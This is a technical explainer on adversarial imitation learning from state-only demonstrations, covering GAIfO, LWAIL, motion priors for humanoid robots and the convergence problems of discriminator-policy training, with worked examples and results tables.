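q holds the robot's joint positions, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its motion, and G gravity. The action u is the set of forces or torques on the joints. Over a short time step Δ, the acceleration is approximately (q̇′ − q̇)/Δ, where q̇′ is the next state's velocity. The two states therefore determine the acceleration, which determines the action. The inverse dynamics of the learner and the expert then almost agree, and the gap approaches zero.

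The equation gives the action only if the state contains every position and velocity and the action is the force itself. If a controller caps the torque, many commands produce the same force, so the motion does not show which command was sent. The equation also has no term for contact. Squeezing a cup slightly harder may not move the fingers or the cup, so recordings of positions and velocities do not show how firmly to grip it.

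Cheng and colleagues extend the result to environments with a small, bounded amount of randomness, where only a narrow range of actions could have produced a given transition. If the policy's action probabilities vary little within that range, they cancel out of the inverse dynamics, leaving only P(s′|s,a), which is the same for the learner and the expert. The probabilities don't cancel if they change sharply within the range, as a deterministic expert's do.

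In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GAIfO's average score was within 4% of GAIL's on each of seven simulated robot tasks. Yang and colleagues had found large differences on some of the same tasks. If each transition in those tasks nearly determines the action, missing information is unlikely to explain the differences. Cheng and colleagues attribute them to implementation details and unstable training. They add that the two algorithms can perform differently even if their objectives are equal, because neither is guaranteed to reach its optimum.

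### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, single transitions often fail to identify the action. In the two-state world from the first section, an attempt to move off the sand fails 40% of the time. The expert never tries, while the learner tries on one visit in ten. About 4% of the learner's sand-to-sand transitions are therefore failed moves, and the discriminator cannot tell them from deliberate stays. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from expert to learner (in the other direction it is infinite, because the learner does things the expert never does) splits into

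0.1036 over (s,a) = 0.0654 over (s,s′) + 0.0382 from the inverse dynamics

Yet a learner that matched the expert's transitions exactly would also match its actions. The expert never goes from sand to firm ground, and the learner can avoid that transition only by never trying to move. The frequencies of transitions therefore identify the policy, even though single transitions do not. The same is true in any state where different mixtures of actions give different distributions over next states. Yang and colleagues' condition of one action per transition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for recovering the expert's actions.

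States alone can't identify the expert's policy if different mixes of actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose the walker on firm ground could also take a short hop that reaches the sand with probability 0.4. Always hopping would then give the same transition probabilities as moving on half the visits and staying on the other half, so no number of state-only recordings could distinguish the two policies.

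### Partly hidden states

A single video frame shows positions but not velocities. Two frames give a velocity, and three give the change in velocity, which, in Cheng and colleagues' argument, reveals the force. For video, Torabi and colleagues therefore give the discriminator three consecutive frames.

A few extra frames do not help if the missing information is older than those frames. Suppose a robot sees a red or a blue light with equal probability, drives down a corridor, and then must turn left after red and right after blue. A learner that always turns the wrong way produces every pair of consecutive images exactly as often as the expert does, so the discriminator on transitions outputs one half throughout. Adding the expert's actions would not help, because a discriminator on single images and actions would also receive equal numbers of left and right turns. The discriminator would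 need an input long enough to include both the light and the turn.

The chain rule still applies if s means the complete state of the environment. Comparing only what a camera records can reduce the divergence but never increase it, so the video may match perfectly even when the full states differ.

### How much practice does the learner need?

The comparisons above treat both occupancy measures as known. Sun and colleagues prove what a learner can achieve from samples. Their algorithm, FAIL, trains a separate policy for each of the H steps in an episode. With the policies for earlier steps fixed, it trains the next one against a discriminator until the distribution of the following state is close to the expert's at that moment. (On the ring, this separates the two walkers if both start from state 0, because one step later they are in different places.)

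Suppose there are K possible actions and the total cost lies between 0 and 1. FAIL's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

H²ε + H²b

after a number of trajectories proportional to HK/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and discriminators. The number of distinct states does not appear, so the bound can apply to images. It grows quickly with the length of the task, however. To hold H²ε at a fixed level, ε has to shrink as 1/H², and the number of trajectories then grows as H⁵. An episode twice as long needs 32 times as many.

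The term b does not shrink with more data. It measures how poorly the discriminators available at one step can represent the average score that a discriminator at the next step would give the expert. Allowing more discriminators reduces b but requires more samples. With no restriction on the discriminators, learning can become impossible, as with the 200 Hopper pairs, because in a large enough environment even a sample from the expert's own policy would share no state with the recordings. Sun and colleagues show that b disappears if the learner can have the expert take over for one step on demand.

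The theorem assumes that the cost depends only on what the learner observes, that the actions are discrete, that the candidate policies include the expert's policy, and that the candidate discriminators include the expert's expected future cost. Outcomes may be random, but the current observation must contain everything that affects what happens next. The theorem does not cover the corridor with the lights.

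State-only examples can still greatly reduce the exploration a learner needs. Sun and colleagues construct environments with two actions and 2^H − 1 states, which we can picture as a binary tree with H levels. An algorithm that learns from reward alone needs on the order of 2^H trajectories to find a nearly optimal policy, or about a million for H = 20. With one recording of the expert's states, the number of trajectories needed is proportional to H, because the learner can try both actions at each branch and keep the one that leads to the recorded state.

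Kidambi and colleagues train a single policy for all time steps and learn a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the present state and action. Unlike inverse dynamics, this forward model does not depend on who chose the actions, and it is well defined when outcomes are random. MobILE, their algorithm, repeatedly runs the policy, updates the model and trains the next policy inside it. The policy minimises

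f(s) − b(s,a)

where f is the discriminator's cost for a state unlike the expert's and b is now a bonus for actions whose outcome the model cannot yet predict well. The bonus lets the policy depart from the expert where it still has something to learn about the environment, and fades as the model improves. The guarantee holds for several classes of environment, including some with continuous actions. It assumes that the candidate models include the true dynamics, that the discriminators include the true cost, which may depend on states or transitions only, and that the learner has a valid bound on the model's error for every state and action.

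Kidambi and colleagues also prove that learning without the expert's actions can take exponentially more samples than learning with them. An expert who presses one of 1,000 buttons gives some idea of why. A recording that includes actions shows which button the expert pressed, while a state-only learner has to try buttons until one has the recorded effect. Kidambi and colleagues conclude that the learner must explore systematically, and that exploring randomly or not at all falls short of the best achievable performance.

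## How well does it learn from state-only examples in practice?

In simulators, GAIfO performed nearly as well as GAIL, even though only GAIL had the expert's actions. Learning is harder from video, on physical robots, and when the expert has a different body. Many of the robots trained with a transition discriminator also receive a hand-written task reward, so their policies are no longer trained to match the expert exactly.

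### GAIfO's first tests

In GAIfO, Torabi and colleagues run GAIL's training loop on state transitions, using TRPO to maximize the reward −log(1 − D(s,s′)). The learner never estimates the expert's actions.

The algorithm was tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, swinging a single pendulum upright, hopping on one leg, and walking on two. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over ten trials, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

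The methods compared with GAIfO included two others that learn from state-only examples. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) uses a learned inverse dynamics model to estimate the expert's missing actions, then trains the learner to imitate them. Time-contrastive networks (TCN) learn a code for each moment of a demonstration, so that moments close together in time have similar codes. The learner's reward at each step depends on how close its code is to the demonstration's code at the same step.

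GAIfO and GAIL both matched the expert on the swing-up task, and GAIfO came close to the expert on the double pendulum. On hopping and walking, GAIfO did far better than BCO or TCN. Torabi and colleagues were surprised that GAIfO was comparable to GAIL without access to the expert's actions.

BCO did very well on the double pendulum, so its guesses about the actions must have been accurate there. It did poorly on the other three tasks, probably because of compounding error. Swinging a pendulum up takes several correct actions in a row, and one mistake lets it drop. TCN did poorly on all four tasks, perhaps because its reward depends on matching the demonstration's timing. A learner that hops correctly but half a hop behind the demonstration gets a low reward. GAIfO's discriminator compares transitions regardless of when they happen, so the delay doesn't lower the reward. Torabi and colleagues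 offer these explanations as hypotheses and did not test them separately.

### Learning from video

In a second set of experiments, the policy and the discriminator received only greyscale images. Both need several frames because a single frame doesn't show velocity. A pendulum that is upright in one frame may be at rest or falling to either side, and each case calls for a different push. Torabi and colleagues therefore gave the policy the four most recent frames.

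GAIfO again beat BCO and TCN by a wide margin. It fell short of the expert, which had access to exact positions and velocities, but matched a policy that TRPO had trained on the true reward from the same kind of images. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the difficulty of controlling a body from images rather than from having to learn the reward.

Video also makes training slower. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (Karnan, Torabi and colleagues, 2022) found that learning to hop from video took more than three times as many practice steps as learning from recorded states. An earlier improvement, VGAIfO, gave the policy readings from the learner's own joint sensors, which are available even when the expert's are not, so only the discriminator had to work from images.

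Karnan and colleagues also give the discriminator estimated states instead of images. During practice, the learner records video of itself and its joint positions and velocities at the same moments. A network called a state observer learns from these pairs to estimate the state from three consecutive frames. It then estimates the expert's states from the demonstration video, and the discriminator compares them with estimates of the learner's states. No one has to label frames, because the learner's sensors supply the correct states.

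Karnan and colleagues found that estimating the learner's states, as well as the expert's, worked better than giving the discriminator the learner's true states, even though those are known. A likely reason is that a discriminator given true states for the learner and estimates for the expert could tell the two apart by the estimation errors alone.

The comparison covered six simulated tasks, with two million steps of practice. The method with the state observer did better than VGAIfO and TCN on all six. On three of them, including hopping, it did about as well as GAIfO with access to the expert's true states.

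These tests are some way from learning from videos found online. The expert and the learner had the same kind of simulated body, and the video showed it from the same outside viewpoint. Karnan and colleagues leave differences in viewpoint and body to future work. The method also requires the learner's state to include everything that matters for the task. For a robot that handles objects, that would include the objects' positions, which joint sensors don't measure.

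### Reducing the amount of practice

A robot that chooses 50 actions per second would need about 11 hours of uninterrupted movement to complete two million steps, and someone would have to pick it up whenever it fell. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) reduces the practice needed by combining GAIfO with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR is a control theory method that directly calculates the best controller when the next state is a linear function of the present state and action and the cost is quadratic.

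A robot's dynamics are not linear, but over a single time step near a familiar trajectory they may be close to it. Each round of the algorithm, LQR+GAIfO, has these steps:

1. Run the current controller and record what happens.
2. Fit a separate linear model for each time step, which predicts the next state from the state and action.
3. Train the discriminator on the learner's and the expert's transitions.
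4. Insert the model's prediction into the discriminator, which gives a cost for every state and action, and approximate that cost with a quadratic function.
5. Calculate a new controller with LQR, limiting how far it can move from the old one.

The learned model is differentiable, unlike the environment, so the learner no longer has to find good actions by trial and error. Suppose the model predicts that s′ = s + 0.1a, and the discriminator's score for a move from s = 0 is highest when s′ = 0.05. The learner can then calculate that a = 0.5 is the best action without trying it.

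Torabi, Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a reaching task with a six-jointed robot arm, in simulation and on the physical robot. They report that it learned from fewer samples than GAIfO. Reaching suits the method because an arm moving through free space has smooth dynamics. A foot striking the ground changes the forces abruptly, so a linear model fitted just before contact would predict badly just after it. The controller is also reliable only near its training trajectories.

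Reusing stored samples is a more general way to reduce the practice needed. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested many methods, each with a single expert trajectory and a million steps of practice. GAIfO averaged 39 across four simulated robots, compared with 106 for the expert's recordings. A state-only version of Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which does reuse samples, averaged 82. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so sample reuse may not account for the whole gap.

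### A distance learned from random behaviour

Yang, Yan and colleagues' own method, LWAIL, uses the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference between policy and expert. The Jensen-Shannon divergence depends only on how often the two produce the same transitions. If an expert stays at position 10 on a line, a policy that stays at 2 and a policy that stays at 8 are both at the maximum divergence from the expert, although the second is much closer. The Wasserstein distance is 8 for the first policy and 2 for the second.

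To calculate it, the discriminator outputs a score w instead of a probability, and training solves

max over w of [ average of w over the expert's transitions − average of w over the policy's ]

subject to |w(x) − w(y)| ≤ d(x,y) for every two transitions x and y, where d is the distance between them. The limit lets the score change only gradually, so transitions near the expert's score better than those further away. (Yang, Yan and colleagues write the score with the opposite sign.)

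How well this works then depends on the distance d. Most methods use the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe the states. In a maze, this distance is small for two points on opposite sides of a wall, even if the way round is long. A learner stuck behind the wall would get nearly as much reward as one on the expert's route.

LWAIL therefore learns a new description of the states before imitation starts. An untrained policy acts at random, and the learner records pairs of consecutive states. From these it trains an intention-conditioned value function, V(s, s₊, z), which estimates the discounted number of visits to state s₊ for a learner that starts in s and heads for a goal z. The function has the form

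V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

where φ and ψ turn states into lists of numbers and T(z) is a matrix that depends on the goal. No actions or rewards are needed, because training treats the next state as if it were the action. States with similar φ have similar prospects of reaching other places. Points on opposite sides of a wall have different prospects, so their φ should differ. LWAIL then keeps φ fixed and gives the discriminator φ(s) and φ(s′) in place of s and s′, which makes d the straight-line distance between these new descriptions. The policy's reward is sigmoid(w).

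Yang, Yan and colleagues prove that in a nearly deterministic environment, the transition occupancy of a policy heading for a goal is approximately a linear function of φ. This suggests that φ contains useful information, but it doesn't prove that distances between φ values reflect how hard it is to get from one state to another.

For the simulated robots, 10,000 random state pairs, equal to 1% of the number of practice steps, were enough to train φ. The table gives average scores from five training runs with one state-only expert trajectory. Of the state-only methods, DIFO came closest to LWAIL on average.

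| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | 58.7 | 29.8 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| LWAIL without φ | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| Expert's recordings | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |

LWAIL had the highest average score, 93% of the expert's. The learned distance made a large difference on Walker2D and Ant but very little on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Ant, five of the other methods scored higher than LWAIL, and one of them scored 132.

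The small practice budget probably hurt some of the older methods. GAIL averaged only 1.9 here, even with the expert's actions. Ho and Ermon's version matched the expert on Hopper, but with 25 million steps of practice instead of one million. GAIfO did much better than GAIL with less information, so differences in implementation may also partly explain GAIL's low score.

In mazes, φ mattered most when the learner started somewhere unfamiliar. When the starting state was slightly perturbed in a medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 143 with φ and −17 without it. When the starting state was not perturbed, the scores were 145 with φ and 118 without it. But φ does not help every method. When Yang, Yan and colleagues added it to WDAIL, another algorithm based on the Wasserstein distance, WDAIL's average score on the four robots fell from 90 to 53.

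### When the expert has a different body

If the expert is a person and the learner a robot, the robot may be unable to produce some of the expert's transitions at all. We can work out how much this costs. Suppose that a share m of the expert's transitions is out of reach. Even if the robot matches the rest in the right proportions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't fall below

H(m/2) − H(m)/2

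where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). With m = 0.2 the minimum is 0.075. With m = 1 it is log 2, the maximum, whatever the robot does. An optimal discriminator then gives the reward −log(1 − 0) = 0 for all of the robot's behaviour, so nothing distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

The usual response is to give the discriminator only features that both bodies can match, which makes a perfect match possible again. A robot with short legs can't copy the length of a person's stride, but it may be able to copy the rhythm of the steps and the angles of the knees. Torabi and colleagues describe earlier methods that learn such features, giving corresponding moments similar codes even when the body or camera angle differs. Someone still has to decide which differences to ignore, as in Christiano's block-stacking example, where hiding the robot's speed made imitation possible.

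Retargeting software can also adapt the recordings by converting each human pose into joint angles for the robot. The converted poses fit the robot's proportions, but its motors may not be strong enough to move between them at the recorded speed. A Wasserstein score helps with this remaining mismatch because it gives partial credit for transitions that are close to the recorded ones.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a simulated character may be unable to reproduce human transitions exactly, and their method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), doesn't require it to.

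### Motion capture as a style reward

Motion capture records a performer's poses but not their muscle forces, so the recordings are state-only examples. Animators have long used them to train simulated characters by motion tracking, which rewards the character for staying close to a chosen clip at every moment. With a large collection of clips, tracking also needs a way to select the right one for each situation.

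Adversarial Motion Priors replaces the tracking reward with one from a discriminator on state transitions. The discriminator learns from all the motion clips together, so the character can get a high reward for any movement that resembles some part of them. The clips don't need labels or a particular order. A separate task reward specifies what the character should achieve, such as walking in a given direction.

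This discriminator outputs an unbounded score, which we can call d to distinguish it from the probability D. Training pushes the score towards 1 on recorded transitions and towards −1 on the policy's, with the losses (d − 1)² and (d + 1)². The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²)

| Score d | Style reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (typical of the recordings) | 1 |
| 0 (equally typical of both) | 0.75 |
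| −1 (typical of the policy) | 0 |

Scores below −1 also give zero. So do scores of 3 or more, because the formula penalises any distance from 1 in either direction.

The score has a simple relation to the discriminators described so far. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives an optimal score of

d* = (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = 2D* − 1

The style reward is therefore 1 − (1 − D*)², which rises with the density ratio, like the other rewards. It is never negative, so it also encourages longer episodes, which is harmless for a character whose episodes end when it falls.

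Peng and colleagues add the style and task rewards, each weighted 0.5. They warn that with many varied clips, the policy may imitate only a few of them, even when others would suit the task better.

### What a task reward does to the imitation

The proof that the policy ends up behaving like the expert no longer applies once a task reward is added. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, d* is 0 everywhere and the style reward is 0.75 for every transition. A constant style reward doesn't hold the policy in place, so even a small difference in task reward will move it away from the match. The policy settles where a further change would lose as much style reward as it gains in task reward.

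Take the earlier expert, who chooses action a 80% of the time and action b 20%, and suppose the task pays more for b. With both weights at 0.5, we can calculate where the policy settles if the discriminator stays optimal:

| Extra task reward for b | Policy's probability of a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 65% |
| 0.36 | 50% |
| 0.70 or more | 0% |

A strong enough task reward makes the policy abandon the expert's usual choice. The policy matches the recordings exactly only if departing from them wouldn't earn more task reward. The method trains the character to do the task in a way that resembles the recordings, and the relative weights of the task and imitation rewards determine how closely.

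In the GAIL and GAIfO experiments, the policy never received the true reward during training, so a high return was evidence of imitation. But a policy trained on the task reward may get a high return without imitating anything, so researchers have to measure its resemblance to the recordings separately.

### Robots trained with motion priors

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the method spread to robots. In 2022, Escontrela and colleagues presented motion priors as a substitute for complex reward functions. Also in 2022, WASABI used a Wasserstein discriminator to learn agile skills from rough, partial demonstrations, and Vollenweider and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a separate discriminator for each style of movement. HumanMimic (2024) applied Wasserstein adversarial imitation to humanoid walking and changes of gait. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applied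 motion priors to humanoids whose appearance constrains their design.

Motion priors have not put an end to reward design. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, trained a humanoid 1.2 metres tall to walk over rough ground without cameras. The simulated training terrain included steps of 8 to 20 cm, slopes of up to 15° and 20 cm kerbs. The policy's task reward has 14 hand-weighted terms, including penalties for collisions, energy use and jerky actions. In simulation, removing the motion prior made the robot less stable on difficult terrain. Removing the component that estimates the robot's true state from noisy sensor readings did more damage. (The style reward printed in the paper, max(0, 1 − d/4), would favour movement that looks unlike the recordings, so it is presumably a misprint of the formula above.)

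Recordings of poses also leave out the forces that keep a robot upright. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, therefore have the discriminator compare the motion of the robot's centre of mass, its momentum, and the timing and force of its contacts with the ground. Motion capture doesn't supply these quantities for a robot, so the examples are movements they calculated by trajectory optimisation. With their method, the robot could survive a 16.7% stronger push in 80% of trials than with an ordinary motion prior. It also recovered in 47.9% less time and followed the commanded velocity with 35.4% less error.

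The fastest of these robots is Huang and colleagues' humanoid, which is 1.8 metres tall and has 17 joints. A lightened version ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. The team measured the track with a tape and took the time from video frames. A smaller humanoid trained the same way took 22 seconds. Huang and colleagues say that other two-legged robots have sprinted faster than human athletes, but with flailing arms and rigid torsos.

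The training data was 268 seconds of human motion capture, retargeted to the robot and divided into standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. Training took about 15 hours on eight graphics processors, which simulated 32,768 robots in parallel. The policy then ran on the physical robot without further training. Because the simulator was fast, there was little need to limit the amount of practice, but it had to be accurate enough for the behaviour to carry over to the physical robot.

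The task reward and various penalties have a weight of 0.8 and the style reward 0.2. The style reward is

0.5 × [ exp(tanh(0.3x)) − 1/e ]

where x is the score of a Wasserstein discriminator. The tanh stays between −1 and 1, so this reward is never negative. When the style reward could be negative, Huang and colleagues report, the policy learned to end episodes early to avoid further penalties. This is the termination bias that Jena and colleagues studied in small grid worlds, here in a full-sized humanoid.

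Each of the four skills has its own discriminator, and the command given to the robot determines which one supplies the reward. To test whether this matters, Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a single discriminator for all the recordings. They measured resemblance by aligning each movement in time with the recording of the commanded skill and averaging the remaining difference, so lower values are better. The last row shows what the robot would score by standing still.

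| | Standing | Turning | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate discriminators | 0.23 | 2.62 | 2.72 | 4.64 |
| One shared discriminator | 0.25 | 5.66 | 3.79 | 5.67 |
| Standing still | – | 5.76 | 6.95 | 14.34 |

With the shared discriminator, the robot turned at only 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6, and it kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time, compared with 33% in the recording. The discriminator scored both standing and turning highly because both occur in the recordings, so it did not penalise standing when the command was to turn. Only the task reward favoured turning, by about 0.03 per step. With a separate discriminator, turning had an advantage of 0.10 to 0.12. Turning correctly was the best policy in both cases, but the 0.03 advantage was too small for the learner to discover how to step round.

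The task reward also produced behaviour that was not in the recordings. None of the four skills was fast cornering, yet the robot leaned more than 25° into turns at 5.5 m/s. In simulation, Huang and colleagues replaced the reward for moving in the right direction with a more conventional one for rotating at the commanded rate, without changing the discriminators. At 6.5 m/s, the robot's turning radius then grew from 24 to 147 metres, and it ran nearly upright.

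The robot is also less stable at 6.5 m/s. In simulation it recovered from every push at speeds up to 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of the strongest backward pushes and 72% of the sideways ones, because its motors were almost at their limits. Above that speed, the robot lowers its body and exaggerates its arm swing, and its gait departs from the recordings. Huang and colleagues say that no motion prior guides these postures and that finding suitable recordings for such speeds is an open problem.

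## Why can training fail to converge?

Adversarial imitation can fail to converge because every policy update changes what the discriminator should output, and every discriminator update changes the policy's reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the policy improves. Here, even if each update is correct given the other network's current state, the policy's behavior may get no closer to the expert's.

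### A game that spirals outwards

A game with two numbers shows the basic problem. One player chooses x and wants the product x·y to be small. The other chooses y and wants it to be large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player gains by changing only their own number. Suppose both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time:

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

If we square both and add, the cross terms cancel, and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the distance from the solution is therefore 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times what it was.

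In imitation learning, let x be how much more often the walker swings its arm than the expert does, and let y be the penalty for swinging it. While x is positive, the penalty rises and the walker swings less. The penalty is highest when x reaches zero, so the walker keeps cutting back and ends up swinging its arm too little. The penalty then falls until it becomes a bonus, and the walker swings too much again.

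Small changes to the rules alter the outcome a good deal. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0:

| Version of the game | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players update at once | 1.64 |
| The second player updates after the first, using the new x | 1.02 |
| Both update at once, and the second player pays a cost of y²/2 | 0.008 |

GAIL's learners take turns, as the players do in the middle row, where they circle the solution at a nearly constant distance. In the last row, the y²/2 penalty damps the motion and the players spiral inwards. GAIL's classification loss has a similar effect, because it penalises confident outputs that the samples don't justify. In the earlier example, where the expert picks one action 80% of the time, linearising the updates around the match shows that both learners spiral in if there is no entropy bonus and the steps are small enough. A Wasserstein discriminator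 has no such damping of its own, because its objective is linear in its score, just as x·y is linear in y.

This result assumes exact gradients and a discriminator that can set its output for each action separately. Each update to a neural network changes many outputs at once, and its gradients are estimated from samples. The game also leaves out the environment.

### What reinforcement learning adds

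The policy gradient is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it is noisy. The noise keeps pushing the learners away from a match even when updates without noise would bring them back, and longer training doesn't remove it. Guan and colleagues prove error bounds with terms that shrink only if each update uses more samples.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. Its estimates are based on rewards that the discriminator has since revised. Suppose the discriminator's output D falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in every state, so that the reward −log(1 − D) falls from 0.69 to 0.51. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the correct value of each state drops from 69.3 to 51.1. But the usual update adds the new reward to the discounted old estimate for the next state, which gives 0.51 + 0.99 × 69.3 = 69.1. Even if every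 estimate moved fully to its new target each time, 37% of the error would remain after 100 rounds of updates.

An error shared by all states acts like a constant added to every reward, which does no harm in a task that never ends. But a discriminator usually changes its output more in some states than in others. The policy may then keep choosing actions that lead to states where the reward has already disappeared. Guan and colleagues point out that a policy-gradient method can be guaranteed to reach the best policy for a fixed reward, but lose that guarantee when reward updates alternate with policy updates.

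Exploration also affects convergence, because the policy supplies half of the discriminator's training data. If the walker stops trying some movement, the discriminator gets no new samples of it, and its output for that movement can drift as it trains on others. The movement's reward may then rise enough that the walker returns to it and has to unlearn it again. Ordinary classifiers don't have this problem because they train on a fixed set of examples.

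### How fast each side should learn

The x·y game also suggests that y should move faster than x. If y is limited to values between −1 and 1, and the second player chooses the best y before every step of x, then y is 1 whenever x is positive and −1 whenever x is negative. So x moves towards zero by 0.1 per step and then stays within 0.1 of it. If instead x moves as far as it can while y stays fixed, x goes to the end of its range, much as the policy overshot in the 80/20 example.

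The policy should therefore change slowly compared with the discriminator. That is one purpose of trust-region steps such as TRPO's, but small changes in action can still have large effects over a long task. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, cite a bound on how far the distribution of visited states can move when the policy changes. If the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities averages δ, the state probabilities change by at most

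2γδ/(1 − γ)

when we add up the changes over all states. The largest possible total is 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches 1.98 at δ = 0.01, so a 1% change in the policy could in the worst case lead to almost entirely different states. Real tasks are usually more forgiving, but the discriminator's scores apply to the states the old policy visited.

Chen and colleagues update the policy by multiplying each action's probability by exp(σQ) and rescaling. They set the step size to σ = √(2 log A/(H²K)) for A actions, episodes of H steps and K rounds of training. With 4 actions, 100 steps and 10,000 rounds, the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes by at most about 1.7% per round. Smaller steps would make the reward more reliable, but the policy would improve too slowly to match the expert in K rounds.

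The other way to keep the discriminator ahead of the policy is to update it more often. In Guan and colleagues' theorems, the error from making only N reward updates before each policy step shrinks like exp(−(1 − γ)²N), up to constants. At γ = 0.99, with the constants set to 1, reducing this error by a factor of 2.7 takes 10,000 reward updates per policy step. GAIL makes only one, since more would require extra computation and risk the overfitting mentioned earlier.

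### Training on samples from old policies

On-policy training discards the samples after each round, which is one reason GAIL needs so many environment steps. Kostrikov and colleagues report that replacing TRPO with PPO reduced the number from 25 million to about 10 million, still too many for most physical robots. Their Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) stores every transition in a replay buffer. After each episode, it updates the discriminator once for every step in the episode, then updates the policy the same number of times, drawing samples for both from the buffer.

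When the discriminator's policy samples come from a replay buffer, it compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. Its optimal logit becomes log(ρ_E/ρ_buffer), where ρ_E and ρ_buffer are the expert's and the buffer's distributions. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and the expert chooses a 80% of the time. Half the buffer comes from an old policy that chose a 50% of the time, and half from the current policy, which already matches the expert. The buffer then contains a 65% of the time. The logit is 0.21 for a and −0.56 for b, so the reward pushes the current policy to choose a more often than the expert does. The distortion fades as newer samples outnumber the old ones.

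One could correct it with importance weights, which multiply each stored sample's loss by

ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_buffer(s,a)

With importance weights, a sample that the current policy produces twice as often as it appears in the buffer would count double. But the learner doesn't know either density, and a few samples with very large weights could dominate an update. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out of their algorithm, DAC, and found that it worked well. Across their simulated robots, DAC needed about a tenth of the interaction on average. They changed the reinforcement learning algorithm as well as the discriminator's data, so the discriminator doesn't account for all of the saving.

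DAC also avoids training on stale rewards. Its replay buffer stores transitions without fixed rewards, and the latest discriminator scores them each time DAC samples them. The value function is still out of date, because it learned from earlier scores.

Chen and colleagues explain why training can still converge when the weights are left out. If each policy differs only slightly from the one before, the recent ones are nearly interchangeable, and averaging over them gives more data but adds a small bias. They prove that an algorithm can reuse samples from the most recent policies and keep its convergence guarantee, provided the number of policies grows more slowly than √K, where K is the number of training rounds. For 10,000 rounds, √K is 100. Their proof assumes unlimited expert data and, in its main form, finitely many states and actions. The theorem supports the idea behind DAC but doesn't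 cover DAC itself, because DAC's buffer goes back to the start of training.

### A controller for the discriminator

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) analyses the instability with control theory, the study of how systems change over time and how to steer them. It models the policy and the discriminator with differential equations, then checks whether a perfect match, with D = 1/2 everywhere, is an equilibrium, meaning a point where both stop changing. It isn't when training includes an entropy bonus, because the bonus still pushes the policy towards randomness.

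Luo and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms don't converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data, but this result depends on the bonus. The bonus moves the point where training settles, for example from 80% to the 76% calculated earlier, but doesn't explain why training oscillates. Luo and colleagues also show that matching the expert is an equilibrium again without the bonus, and Ho and Ermon left the bonus out of nearly all their experiments.

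To design a remedy, Luo and colleagues simplify the task to a single step and add two correction terms. One pulls D towards 1/2 with strength k, and the other cancels the policy's drift. They prove that the corrected system converges if it starts close enough to the match. The correction to the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which are exactly what the learner lacks, so the practical method keeps only the discriminator's term. It subtracts

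(k/2)(D − 1/2)²

from the discriminator's objective on every sample. Luo and colleagues say that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step.

Once the policy's drift is gone, the paper's equations are stable near the match even without the pull towards 1/2 (k = 0), because the classification loss already damps them. The proof therefore doesn't show that the pull produces the stability. (The paper's determinant also has a minus sign where its equations give a plus, which makes the stated conditions stricter than necessary.) In practice, the pull may help simply by making the reward less extreme. If 90% of the samples of some pair are the expert's, the optimal D is 0.90 without the pull, 0.86 with k = 1 and 0.62 with k = 10. The reward for that pair falls from 2.30 without the pull to 0.96 with k = 10.

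The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Luo and colleagues added the term to DAC and trained on four expert trajectories, with five runs per task. The table gives the number of gradient updates needed to reach 95% of the maximum return, and the final return with its standard deviation.

| Task | Updates, DAC | Updates, with controller | Return, DAC | Return, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
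| HalfCheetah | 130,000 | 80,000 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 510,000 | 60,000 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 20,000 | 10,000 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 920,000 | 340,000 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker2d | 430,000 | 410,000 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

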